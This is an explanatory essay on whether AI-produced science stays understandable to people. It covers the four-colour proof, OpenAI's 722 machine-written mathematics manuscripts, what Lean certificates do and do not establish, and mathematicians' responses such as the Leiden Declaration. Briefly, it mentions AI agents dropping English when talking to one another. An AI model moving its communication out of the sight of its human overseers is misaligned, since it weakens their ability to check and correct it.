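# Keeping science usable by people as AI systems do more of the research

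## What it means for science to stay usable by people

The scientific record is the body of published papers, data, code and proofs that researchers cite and build on. No single institution keeps it. Journals and preprint servers hold the papers, and public databases such as UniProt, a catalogue of proteins, hold much of the data. Mathematicians have recently added a new kind of archive. Examples in Terence Tao's *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) include Mathlib, a unified library of mathematics in a formal language that a computer can check, and Palomar, a registry of formalised proofs. All these archives, together with the standards and referees that determine what enters them, make up the epistemic infrastructure of science, which people use to store, check and pass on knowledge.

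For most of its history, the scientific record had only human readers, but software now reads it too. Developers train language models on it, search tools summarise it, and AI research agents (systems that carry out several steps of research with little human direction) draw on it as they work. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) quoted a computer scientist who predicted a time when research is "mostly read by machines". Software works best with uniform fields and stable identifiers, while a person needs an explanation and some way to judge whether to believe it. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google (2026) expect that agents may one day reorganise archives on their own, and so influence which parts of knowledge people can still find and follow.

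Software also writes a growing share of the scientific record. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) observes that AI systems now generate hypotheses, run analyses and write papers. In mathematics, they propose intermediate lemmas, translate informal arguments into formal ones and in some settings construct large parts of a proof, according to *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* (Enayat, 2026). *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) divides the year into before and after 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model. It is less clear which tasks still need people. *Calabi-Yau at 50* gives one as deciding what is worth asking, though it is neutral on whether AI will one day manage that too. Checking results may be another. Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, uses AI to speed up routine work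 and verifies the output independently, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026). The same survey reports Tao's warning that machines may produce proofs faster than mathematicians can verify, explain and absorb them.

### Four senses of access

"Access" to science can mean at least four things. People can reach a result if they can find the paper, open the data and afford the fee. They can comprehend it if they can explain the claim and its assumptions, methods and limits. They can challenge it, and get it rejected if it is wrong. And a community can keep enough skill to continue the work if a particular tool disappeared. Heidari and Mohseni, a computer scientist and a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, treat comprehension, challenge and skill as the three dimensions of understanding. They think people will often still be able to comprehend what AI systems produce, but that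 over-reliance on AI more readily weakens their ability to challenge results and their skill to work without the system.

The diabetes drug metformin shows how far these senses can come apart. Millions of people have taken it over more than 70 years, and researchers still do not fully understand how it works, as the computational biologist Matthew Carter points out in *The Legibility Problem* (2026). Patients can reach it easily enough. Sceptics can challenge it as well, since anyone who doubts that it works can read the trials, find fault with them and run another, all without a theory of the mechanism. The skills are in good order too, because the drug came out of a long chain of human work that began with herbal medicine and ended in clinical trials. Comprehension is what falls short, and only on the question of why the drug works. (A lucid paper behind a subscription fails the other way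 round: any specialist could follow it, and many cannot get it.)

Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium that way. Heidari and Mohseni see no reason to withhold such treatments, provided they are recorded as verified but not yet understood and researchers keep looking for the explanation. They admit that explaining a drug that already works takes money that could go toward finding the next one, and that if AI could cure a disease years sooner, people would die because of a rule that slowed it down.

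### Knowing on trust, and understanding

Most of what anyone knows about science comes from what experts tell them. As Marchal and colleagues note, no one has the time or capacity to master every subject. A patient can know that metformin works because her doctor told her so, but understanding takes more than being told. She has to grasp the doctor's explanation herself before she can use it to predict anything or to argue back.

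Heidari and Mohseni illustrate the difference with an imaginary oracle that answers every question correctly but gives no reasons. If someone asks for a vaccine, it supplies one that works. Most people would use the vaccine, and Heidari and Mohseni think they should. But nobody could explain why it worked, or continue the research if the oracle were gone.

One objection is that science has always relied on trust. Few physicists can derive the results that their instruments depend on, and few researchers could do by hand what their statistics package does. Heidari and Mohseni reply that when a physicist relies on a colleague, somebody understands the work, and others can question that person and hold her to account. When nobody understands an AI system's output, the scientific community as a whole lacks that understanding. A critic can answer that trust requires only a proven record of reliability.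 Heidari and Mohseni concede that such a record may be enough for knowledge, so the remaining dispute is whether science aims at more than dependable answers.

Their most practical argument for human understanding is that it helps people catch errors. A community that understands its results can notice when something has gone wrong, including with the systems it relies on, and a good record in familiar domains does not guarantee accuracy in new ones. They acknowledge that this argument would weaken if people could independently confirm that AI systems were reliable and pursued human ends. That would leave the claims that understanding is valuable in itself and that a society cannot govern what it is unable to contest.

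### A proof that nobody could survey

Mathematicians met a version of this problem half a century ago. The four-colour theorem holds that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no two countries sharing a border have the same colour. Francis Guthrie raised the question in 1852, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken settled it in 1976 with a proof that relied on a computer.

Appel and Haken explained the method in an account for general readers. If some maps needed five colours, one of them would be the smallest. In 1879 Alfred Kempe showed that this smallest map would have to contain a country with two, three, four or five neighbours. Ruling out all four cases would prove that no map needs five colours. Kempe ruled out two, three and four neighbours, but his argument for five was wrong, as Percy Heawood pointed out 11 years later. To repair it, Appel and Haken drew up a list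 of some 1,500 larger arrangements of countries, called configurations. They then had to prove that every map contains at least one configuration from the list, and that none of them can occur in a smallest five-colour map.

For the first task, Appel and Haken used a kind of bookkeeping. They gave each country with *k* neighbours a charge of 6 − *k*, so that the charges over a whole map of the relevant kind add up to exactly 12. They then moved charge from country to country by fixed rules. The total is still 12, so at least one country must end up with a positive charge, and a mathematician can list every neighbourhood in which that could happen. In one simple scheme, each country with five neighbours gives a fifth of a unit to every neighbour that itself has seven or more. The resulting list has only two entries: a pair of adjoining five-neighbour countries, and a five-neighbour country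 beside a six-neighbour one. The known methods can't rule either entry out of a smallest five-colour map, so this scheme does not give a proof. Appel and Haken made some 500 changes to their own first attempt before they could rule out every entry on the list.

People can check that part by hand in a couple of months. The second task requires a program to work through the possible colourings of the ring of countries around each configuration. Every extra country in the ring multiplies the computing time by about four, and the rings went up to 14. The whole project took 1,200 hours on three computers, and the final proof used 1,482 of these computer reductions, though *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) gives the number of cases as 1,834. The journal's referees used the authors' notes to check the bookkeeping and ran an independent program to check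 the rest.

*Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) retells Appel's story of a talk at Berkeley where the audience's objections to the proof split by age. Those over forty could not believe a proof by computer, while those under forty could not believe one that contained 700 pages of hand calculation. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued, on Secco and Pereira's reconstruction, that a proof is traditionally convincing, can be formalized, and can be surveyed by a person, and that the new proof lacked the last of these features. Accepting it meant trusting a machine to have run correctly, much as a chemist trusts an instrument, so in his view the four-colour theorem was the first theorem that people knew by something like experiment.

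Other philosophers disagreed. Paul Teller thought Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of it. A difficult proof by a good mathematician is still an ordinary proof, even though many people cannot follow it. Tyler Burge compares the computer with memory, and Duede and Davey adopt his reply. A mathematician who remembers that she proved a lemma this morning is not running an experiment on her brain. She may rely on the memory unless she has grounds to doubt it, and she may rely in the same way on a program that carries out her reasoning faster than she can.

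That defence works only because Appel and Haken knew what their program was doing at each step, which nobody knows of a trained neural network. Duede and Davey compare relying on a network to relying on a genius whose reasoning no one can follow. They think a good track record gives grounds for belief, but they would not call the result mathematical knowledge. They propose passing the network's output to a simple, transparent proof checker. Lean, a formal language and proof checker, now does this job for many mathematicians. With such a check, people can know that a theorem is true even if they understand neither the network nor the proof.

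They may still not know why it is true because, as Enayat stresses, a proof can certify a conclusion without explaining it. He recalls another imaginary oracle, described by the philosopher of mathematics Yehuda Rav in 1999, which answers "true" or "false" to any mathematical statement typed into it. Such a machine would not make proofs redundant, because mathematicians use proofs to learn methods and find connections between fields as well as to establish truth. That is why they keep looking for new proofs of theorems they have already proved.

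By this measure the proof of the four-colour theorem does better than its reputation suggests. Its plan fits into a few paragraphs, and specialists can explain and defend it, though no person can go through the mass of cases underneath. Outsiders could also challenge the proof. In the 1980s an engineering student, Ulrich Schmidt, found an error in it, and Appel and Haken had to explain why the result still held.

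### Carter's legibility problem

Carter worries about results whose plan would also be beyond people's reach. His "legibility problem" is the risk that the knowledge AI systems produce becomes incompatible with human understanding. He starts from chess, where grandmasters study and trust computer moves that they cannot always explain, and he sees two ways science could follow. AI systems may come to use concepts that people do not have, and may present their findings in forms suited to other AI systems. Or people may be able to understand each finding, but there may be too many for any institution to sort, so that useful discoveries go unused.

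Carter is asking whether people will understand what AI systems produce, whereas interpretability studies what goes on inside a trained model. People can have either kind of understanding without the other. The mathematicians behind the four-colour proof knew exactly how their program worked but could not survey what it produced. Conversely, a language model whose workings nobody understands can write a half-page proof that any student can follow. Progress on interpretability would therefore not settle Carter's question.

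Carter also accepts, as many people who share his worry would not, that "some loss of legibility may be inevitable" if the point of building AI scientists is to get breakthroughs. Scientists took generations to learn the new concepts that germ theory and quantum mechanics required, and AI systems might bring changes of that size within years or months. So instead of slowing research down, he wants new forums to store AI findings where people can question them, and systems built to explain discoveries rather than make them.

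How much of this will happen is conjecture. As he acknowledges, chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, and his example of AI agents that drop English when talking to one another comes from a social network he considers closer to slop than to science. His own example of metformin also complicates his claim that people cannot deploy a discovery they cannot interpret, since doctors evidently need to know what a drug does and at what dose, but not how it works. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Scott Armstrong read the early evidence more calmly. They think people will still understand a machine's proof, but some weeks after it appears instead of beforehand. The essay takes no position on this, because in September 2026 its author knew of nobody who had yet read the 166 pages in question.

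### Illusions of understanding

People can also lose their grasp of a subject without noticing. Messeri and Crockett, an anthropologist and a psychologist, argued this in 2024, before AI systems could do most of what they do now. They found four hopes in what scientists had published about the promise of AI: that it would digest the literature, stand in for human participants or other sources of data, analyse data too complex for people, and judge papers without bias. They argued that each hope encourages researchers to trust the tool as a colleague, and that this trust exposes them to three illusions.

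The first illusion is one of explanatory depth, in which a scientist has a model that predicts something accurately and believes that she therefore understands it. The second is one of breadth, in which researchers drift towards questions that AI tools handle well and mistake these for all the questions there are. Something similar happened when social scientists moved their studies online, and questionnaires, which are easy to run there, crowded out the observation of behaviour. The third is one of objectivity, in which researchers believe that a tool has no point of view, although it reflects the views of its developers and those in its training data. Messeri and Crockett fear a science in which "we produce more but understand less".

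The evidence is strongest for the illusion of depth. In one experiment they cite, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon claimed to understand it better themselves, though nobody had explained it to them. In another, students who answered test questions with AI help overestimated what they knew. The participants were online volunteers and students, so we can only guess how far the findings apply to specialists in their own field. The argument about breadth and objectivity relies more on analogy and the history of science. Better models would not refute it, however, because the mistake is the reader's. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion, though they have a much lower opinion of the technology. In their view, language models only continue patterns in text, and the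 danger is that a fluent answer makes readers feel they know something when they haven't done the work of judging it.

Messeri and Crockett do not want scientists to give up AI. They suspect the risk to an individual researcher may be low when she uses it within her expertise, for instance to write code she could have written herself with more time. This applies only if she has already learned to write such code.

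## OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by an unreleased AI model. Anyone can read them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Some of them, if correct, settle questions that mathematicians have worked on for generations. Others are so specialised that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of the questions and suspected that the model had posed them itself, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

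### What OpenAI released

According to OpenAI's short announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a result took on average about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of the chatbot. The announcement also provides ten summaries of the model's reasoning. The larger figures come from the GitHub repository. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and sorted the papers into 372 families, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. A family has about two papers on average and can include a main result along with companion arguments, consequences or alternative proofs.

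Most results came from one fixed procedure, though OpenAI lists exceptions, including a theorem about the Riemann zeta function and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the company told *Scientific American* nearly every paper answered a single prompt given to a single agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advises people to treat that claim as unverified until they can use the model and repeat the work. Outsiders can inspect the proofs, but they can't yet check how the model found them.

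By the count in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems (about 234) and solutions to special cases of another 27% (about 100). In 78 cases the result is a counterexample, which readers can sometimes check without following a long argument. Most of the rest are general proofs.

The model's success rate is harder to determine. Leech and colleagues divide 372 by 4,000 to get about 9%, and note that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%. But OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so the model may have solved many lesser problems whose solutions were not published. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the list of problems the model failed to solve, which OpenAI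 says number in the thousands. Mathematicians could then calculate the rate themselves and see which kinds of problems the model still can't solve.

Press reports gave other totals. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* counts 719 manuscripts, evidently because OpenAI withdrew three on 7 October, and its headline treats every manuscript as a proof. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) counts each family as a solved problem, although OpenAI claims full solutions for fewer than two thirds of the families. Engadget wrote that OpenAI's advisory group, a panel of mathematicians based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, had confirmed the breakthroughs. The group had stressed that its part in the release did not validate the results, as Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model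 AI* reports. International Business Times Australia, citing *Scientific American*, reports that OpenAI published none of the prompts, but Leech and colleagues found prompts for the ten results that also have reasoning summaries.

### What a Lean certificate establishes

About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean. If each family has one main result, that is some 156 families.

To formalise a theorem in Lean, someone first defines every object in it or takes the definitions from Mathlib, the shared library. They then state the theorem using those definitions, and they or an AI system write the proof. The kernel, a small program at the centre of Lean, checks that every step follows logically from the axioms, the definitions and earlier theorems. An author can type "sorry" in place of a step they have not worked out. Lean will carry on but flag the gap, so a finished certificate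 contains no "sorry".

Readers can download the files and run the check themselves, so they do not have to trust the author or the AI model. They also do not have to rely on a single program, since Lean's website reports that a public benchmark of independent proof checkers is live. This is close to the simple, transparent checker that Duede and Davey wanted to place behind a neural network. For a 200-page argument by a machine, it guards against false steps better than most referees could.

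What Lean certifies, though, is the formal statement. Somebody still has to judge whether that statement says what the mathematicians meant. Take Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is 3 + 7. Suppose that someone types it into Lean and leaves a stray condition in the first line:

```
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h₁ : Even n) (h₂ : 2 < n) (h₃ : n < 2) :
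    ∃ p q : ℕ, Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime q ∧ n = p + q := by
  exfalso
  omega
```

The first line names the theorem and requires *n* to be even, greater than 2 and, by mistake, less than 2. The second line gives the conclusion, that there are primes *p* and *q* which add up to *n*. The last two lines are the proof. The command "exfalso" changes the goal to showing that the conditions contradict one another, and "omega", an automatic procedure for simple arithmetic, shows that they do. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepts the proof. The file now holds a theorem called "goldbach", with no errors and no "sorry", but the theorem contains no information about primes. It is true of every number that meets its conditions only because no number does, and logicians call such a statement vacuous.

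This example is invented, and anyone who reads the first line will spot the mistake. In research mathematics, the conflict could be between two definitions in different files. To guard against this, the formaliser can prove that at least one object satisfies the conditions (here she would try 4 and find that it fails the third) and use definitions that other mathematicians already rely on. A vacuous statement is only the crudest kind of mismatch. A formal theorem may also cover fewer cases than the original problem, or assume a condition that its author still had to prove.

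How serious the gap is depends on the theorem, and the zeta function result is a favourable case. The zeros that govern how regularly the primes are spaced all lie in a vertical strip where one coordinate, the real part, runs from 0 to 1. According to the Riemann hypothesis, they all lie on the centre line, at ½. OpenAI's paper claims that none has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none would lie below 1/8 either, so the result would rule out zeros in a quarter of the strip. Earlier work had ruled them out only in a narrowing sliver. The paper is 199 pages long, but Leech and colleagues point out that the formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function. A specialist can therefore check whether it states the right theorem by reading those lines and looking up a familiar definition. Leech and colleagues see little room for rigging, and they link to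 someone else's replication of the check.

Few theorems are likely to be this convenient. Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release, when nobody had confirmed that the formal statements as a whole matched the original problems.

A certificate can also differ from the paper it accompanies, even when the formal statement is right. In September OpenAI had published a disputed solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge compared the two and found that the Lean code does not correspond to the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, Lean has not checked the argument that mathematicians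 find when they study the paper for its ideas, and the argument it did check exists only as code.

A certificate also doesn't show that a result is new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, said GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found existing solutions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. Anyone who formalised those solutions correctly would have had valid certificates for results that were already known.

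A Lean file doesn't explain why a theorem holds. It records every inference at the same level of detail, so the key idea looks like any other line. Experts have begun to supply this explanation for the zeta result. Frank Calegari, a number theorist, called it a very strong intermediate result that no one had imagined proving without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. His comment helps other mathematicians judge how surprising the result is. The paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible, which gives specialists at least a starting point.

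### What readers found

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two had taken from it. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the company also revised 14 more, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying which results depended on which. Each withdrawn manuscript now has a note explaining the gap, and OpenAI has promised to keep earlier versions public when it corrects a paper.

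Seventeen manuscripts out of 722 is just over 2%. Leech and colleagues consider repairs of this kind normal in frontier mathematics, which is fair, and a public history of corrections is more than many journals offer. But these faults came to light in about a day, so the count is a lower limit. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the majority that have no Lean proof.

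How the error spread matters more than the count. In a collection that one model wrote in one campaign, papers depend on other papers that nobody has checked. For example, one of OpenAI's papers concerns Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method of deciding whether a polynomial equation has a solution. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such method exists for whole-number solutions, but the version for fractions stayed open. OpenAI's 62-page paper on that version depends on two other new results from the same release, both unconfirmed when Leech and colleagues described it. A referee who finds no fault in the paper has therefore shown only that its theorem holds if those two results do. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, was not surprised that an error had spread between manuscripts. He thought OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs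 first.

Readability was uneven. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Her report is more worrying than Bauerschmidt's because her colleague already knew the problem and wanted to know the answer. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was kinder, saying that the papers he looked at did a better job of citing other authors. These are first impressions from a handful of people, and nobody has surveyed the whole collection for clarity.

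Finding the papers worth reading takes effort. OpenAI supplied an index of abstracts about 40 pages long, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even that overwhelming. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a leading advocate of Lean, went through 30 manuscripts in his own field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. It is unclear from Infobae's report whether that means one of the seven or one of all 30. Either proportion is well below the 42% for the whole collection, although that figure counts main results and Buzzard counted manuscripts.

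Other readers began to build guides to the manuscripts themselves. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide on the website of the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, sorts 103 families and their 188 papers under headings such as theoretical computer science and combinatorics. It links each title to the paper and puts a badge on families that have a Lean proof. A computer scientist can use it to find out in a minute that the release includes a claimed faster way to multiply matrices and a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central assumption about which problems computers can solve even approximately. The guide is based on the repository as of 7 October, one day after the release.

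Confirmation has come more slowly. The zeta theorem has a replicated Lean check and at least one follow-up paper. A follow-up is good evidence that other people can use a result, though an author can cite a theorem without being able to explain it. At the end of November, Infobae reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, the same share as in the first week. Either OpenAI had added few formal proofs by then or Infobae was repeating the earlier figure. Buzzard had predicted that acceptance by the community would take time.

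### The releases of May and August

OpenAI had published its mathematics differently in May, when it announced that an unreleased model had disproved the unit-distance conjecture. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points allow five such pairs when they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured that for large *n* the maximum number of pairs grows only barely faster than *n*, and the model's construction showed that it can grow faster than that.

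Mathematicians verified this result in a companion paper. There were nine of them, according to Mentat's *The redemption proof*, including Thomas Bloom, who maintains the standard archive of Erdős problems and had exposed the mistaken claims of October 2025. He was unusually well placed to judge whether the problem was really open and whether the model had really answered it, the two questions a Lean certificate cannot settle.

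By August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* listed five later papers that built on the unit-distance disproof. In one, Bloom and three co-authors show that the sum-product conjecture, about how numbers behave under addition and multiplication, is false for real numbers. Another concerns how long a computer must take to find the two points furthest apart in a large set. Being able to extend a result is part of understanding it, and by that test people understood the disproof within three months. But it had advantages that few of the October papers share. It was a single result about a question a schoolchild can follow, and several experts were paying attention to it at once. If each family of October papers needed nine mathematicians, OpenAI would have to fill more than 3,300 places.

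The August release contained ten results on problems that had been open for a decade or more. They included new limits on how densely spheres can pack in high dimensions and the disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Alain Connes. OpenAI said the computing needed to find all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000. People then prepared the manuscripts with the help of the same model, which also wrote a Lean proof for each result and a narration of its thinking. Quartz (2026) reported that the material totaled 249 pages and that the Lean files left no step unproved. OpenAI said it took responsibility for the correctness of the proofs.

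In August every result had a formal proof and a walkthrough, but in October fewer than half of the main results had a formal proof, and fewer than 3% of the families had an account of the reasoning. Leech and colleagues object to calling even those accounts "reasoning traces", because OpenAI published only a compressed summary of the model's attempts. OpenAI now described the manuscripts as raw research data rather than polished papers, and warned that some of the results without formal proofs could have problems. It also promised better exposition and citations in future releases.

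There is still a case for publishing early. A mathematician who has spent years on one of the 372 problems would presumably rather see a rough proof now than a clear one next year. Publication also lets anyone look for errors in the manuscripts, most of which were unverified. Townsend's suggestion to announce the verified manuscripts first would only have delayed the others, and it would have given readers an obvious place to start.

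### What it would cost to read them

Nobody knows how long mathematicians would take to work through the collection. If, for illustration, each of the 372 families needed two experts for four weeks, the work would take 2 × 4 × 372 = 2,976 person-weeks, or 62 person-years at 48 working weeks a year. Four weeks is a reasonable assumption, because checking the hand-checkable part of the four-colour proof takes a couple of months, and the zeta paper alone is 199 pages long.

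The total depends heavily on the assumptions. About 156 families have a Lean proof, which could let readers look for ideas instead of errors. If that cut the reading to one week for each of these families, the total would fall to between 42 and 43 person-years. If mathematicians everywhere were as selective as Buzzard and kept only seven papers in every thirty, it would fall to about 14 or 15, plus the time they spent choosing. But the reading can't be spread across all mathematicians, because perhaps only a few dozen people in the world could judge a given paper in a narrow field. Those people also have their own students, teaching and research.

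Producing the results was much cheaper than reading them. Leech and colleagues guess, very roughly, that each one cost $100 to $1,000 in computing, or $37,000 to $372,000 for all 372. At the same rate, all 4,000 problems, including the failures, would have cost $400,000 to $4 million. If a mathematician costs $100,000 a year (another assumption, and a modest one), 62 person-years of reading cost $6.2 million. The imbalance is likely to grow, since computing tends to get cheaper and mathematicians do not read any faster.

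AI systems could do some of the reading. They can already write Lean proofs, and they could draft explanations, trace which papers depend on which and answer a reader's questions about a difficult step. That would lower the estimate, perhaps by a lot. People would still need to read the manuscripts if the aim is for people to understand them. A reader who relies on a model's explanation of its own proof also needs a way to tell when the explanation is wrong. She can check individual steps against a Lean file if it contains the same argument.

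OpenAI tried another arrangement for three further results, which it announced on 26 October. It published the first directly, a proof that extends the Kakeya conjecture, a problem about rotating a needle in the smallest possible space, to any number of dimensions. It also published the second, a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast computers can solve certain logical puzzles, but with a group of experts to examine it. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that the group includes two of the people who proposed the hypothesis. They stressed that taking part did not amount to certifying the result, and Ryan Williams of MIT, a member of the group, said that they would not be paid. A committee of five physicists is holding back the text of the third, a 1,147-page proof in mathematical physics, until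 it is convinced that the proof is correct.

Expert groups may well produce better explanations than a repository. But where the text stays private in the meantime, fewer people can look for errors. The groups also depend on well-known researchers giving their time. The group examining the Exponential Time Hypothesis asked how the field should reward people who check and explain AI results, and how it should support students.

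In its October announcement, OpenAI promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes on understanding major results produced by AI. It said details would follow soon, but named no sum, dates or organisers. It is unclear whether any of these events has taken place.

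## The terms mathematicians have set for AI-produced results

OpenAI promised to fund workshops a week after nine prominent mathematicians recommended that AI companies pay for such work. Their recommendations were the most detailed of several statements that mathematicians issued about AI in 2026. A working group published the Leiden Declaration, a set of principles for the whole field, in June, and 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, signed a letter of protest in September. All of these statements are based on the idea that the purpose of mathematics is human understanding. The best-known argument for that idea is William Thurston's 1994 essay.

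### Thurston's argument

Collas (2026) recounts in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that the Fields medallist Thurston, in his essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics instead of how they prove theorems. Mathematicians can advance understanding without proving anything new, for example by finding a better definition or a clearer explanation. Proving a theorem that almost nobody else understands adds little. Much of what mathematicians know never reaches their papers. They pass it on in conversation and lectures, so a subject survives only while enough people are working on it.

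Thurston's main evidence was his own career. As a young man he worked on foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers, and quickly proved a series of impressive theorems. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising students to avoid it, because they thought he was completing it. Good questions remained, but outsiders found his papers hard to read, and people who had wanted to understand foliations for themselves saw little left to do. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more time explaining the background. He probably proved fewer theorems as a result, but many more people took up the subject.

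He saw the dispute over the four-colour theorem in the same way. He thought most critics wanted a proof they could understand, and did not doubt that the theorem was true.

Thurston is one person describing two fields, so his account is weak evidence for how mathematics works in general. But it is the closest precedent for what OpenAI did in October, and Thurston was at least available to answer questions. A harder objection is that engineers and physicists mostly want answers, regardless of what mathematicians enjoy. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, replies that people can't work out what they need to know without enough understanding to ask. For instance, an engineer might get a correct answer about an equation that does not describe her bridge.

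### The Leiden Declaration

The declaration grew out of a conference at Leiden University in September 2025, where about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists discussed the mechanisation of mathematics. Sixteen of them wrote the text over the following eight months and published it on 2 June 2026. Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues (2026), in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, list five values and five threats:

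| Value | Threat |
|---|---|
| Proofs give certainty and show why a result is true | AI systems produce convincing arguments that may be wrong, which puts referees under pressure |
| Named authors take credit for results and responsibility for errors | Models reuse ideas without citing the people who had them |
| Anyone can check an argument without proprietary knowledge or equipment | Hiring and funding favour work done with AI, so researchers who lack the tools or refuse to use them lose out |
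| Mathematicians judge work by shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance | Companies announce results in press releases before experts can assess them |
| Mathematicians choose their own questions and develop the judgement to choose well | Researchers favour questions that suit automation, and broader understanding of the field may disappear for good |

The pairs are less distinct than they look in a table. For example, errors that are hard to spot also make a proof harder for outsiders to check.

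Alper and colleagues address most of their recommendations to mathematicians and the bodies that represent them. They say authors should add a section to each paper disclosing the tools and computing they used, and should take sole responsibility for the paper's correctness. Professional societies should insist that results appear in peer-reviewed journals, proceedings or books, and that blog posts and press releases only supplement these publications. They also want societies and funders to support public laboratories for automated mathematics that are administratively and financially independent of industry, and governments to pay for public computing.

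Alper and colleagues suggest that societies could require "human descriptions of central arguments obtained by automated tools", which a Lean certificate does not provide. This recommendation bears most directly on understanding, but they offer it only as one example of a standard that societies might adopt. A journal that adopted it would need some way to tell whether the author could explain the argument without a model's help. The conversations and lectures Thurston describes would test this better than another written text.

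The declaration is endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, the field's worldwide body, as well as the Royal Dutch Mathematical Society, the Mathlib Initiative, and the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University. More than 150 professors backed it at its launch, according to The Straits Times' *Mathematicians say ‘don't believe hype’ on AI capabilities*, and by 24 November it had 4,445 signatories. Peter Scholze is one of the Fields medallists who praised it. In the press release, reproduced in Silicon Reckoner (2026), he said that he works on his mathematical ideas without AI and tries not to read text written by it.

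### Disputes over credit

Attribution became a public dispute in August, when OpenAI released ten results on problems that it said had seen no progress for at least a decade. Steven Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, found that the proof about packing spheres in high dimensions relied on an argument from a 2016 paper he had co-written, and that OpenAI's paper presented the argument as its own. He told Scientific American that the problem looked systematic and pointed to research misconduct (*OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*).

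Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge had a similar complaint about another result. A group is a set of objects with a rule for combining them, and mathematicians had long wondered whether simpler groups can approximate every group in a particular way. OpenAI's paper presented a group that they cannot approximate. The key step combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019, so people had been making progress on the problem after all. Fournier-Facio thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit in the paper, and he blamed the company's publicity.

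OpenAI corrected its claim about the lack of progress, promised small updates to the paper, and said it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians. The two complaints show that OpenAI's publicity was wrong and that at least one important citation was missing, but not that anyone left it out on purpose. The model might have learned Miller's argument in training or found it independently, and a reader of the proof cannot tell which. Under the usual norms of mathematics, the paper should have cited him either way.

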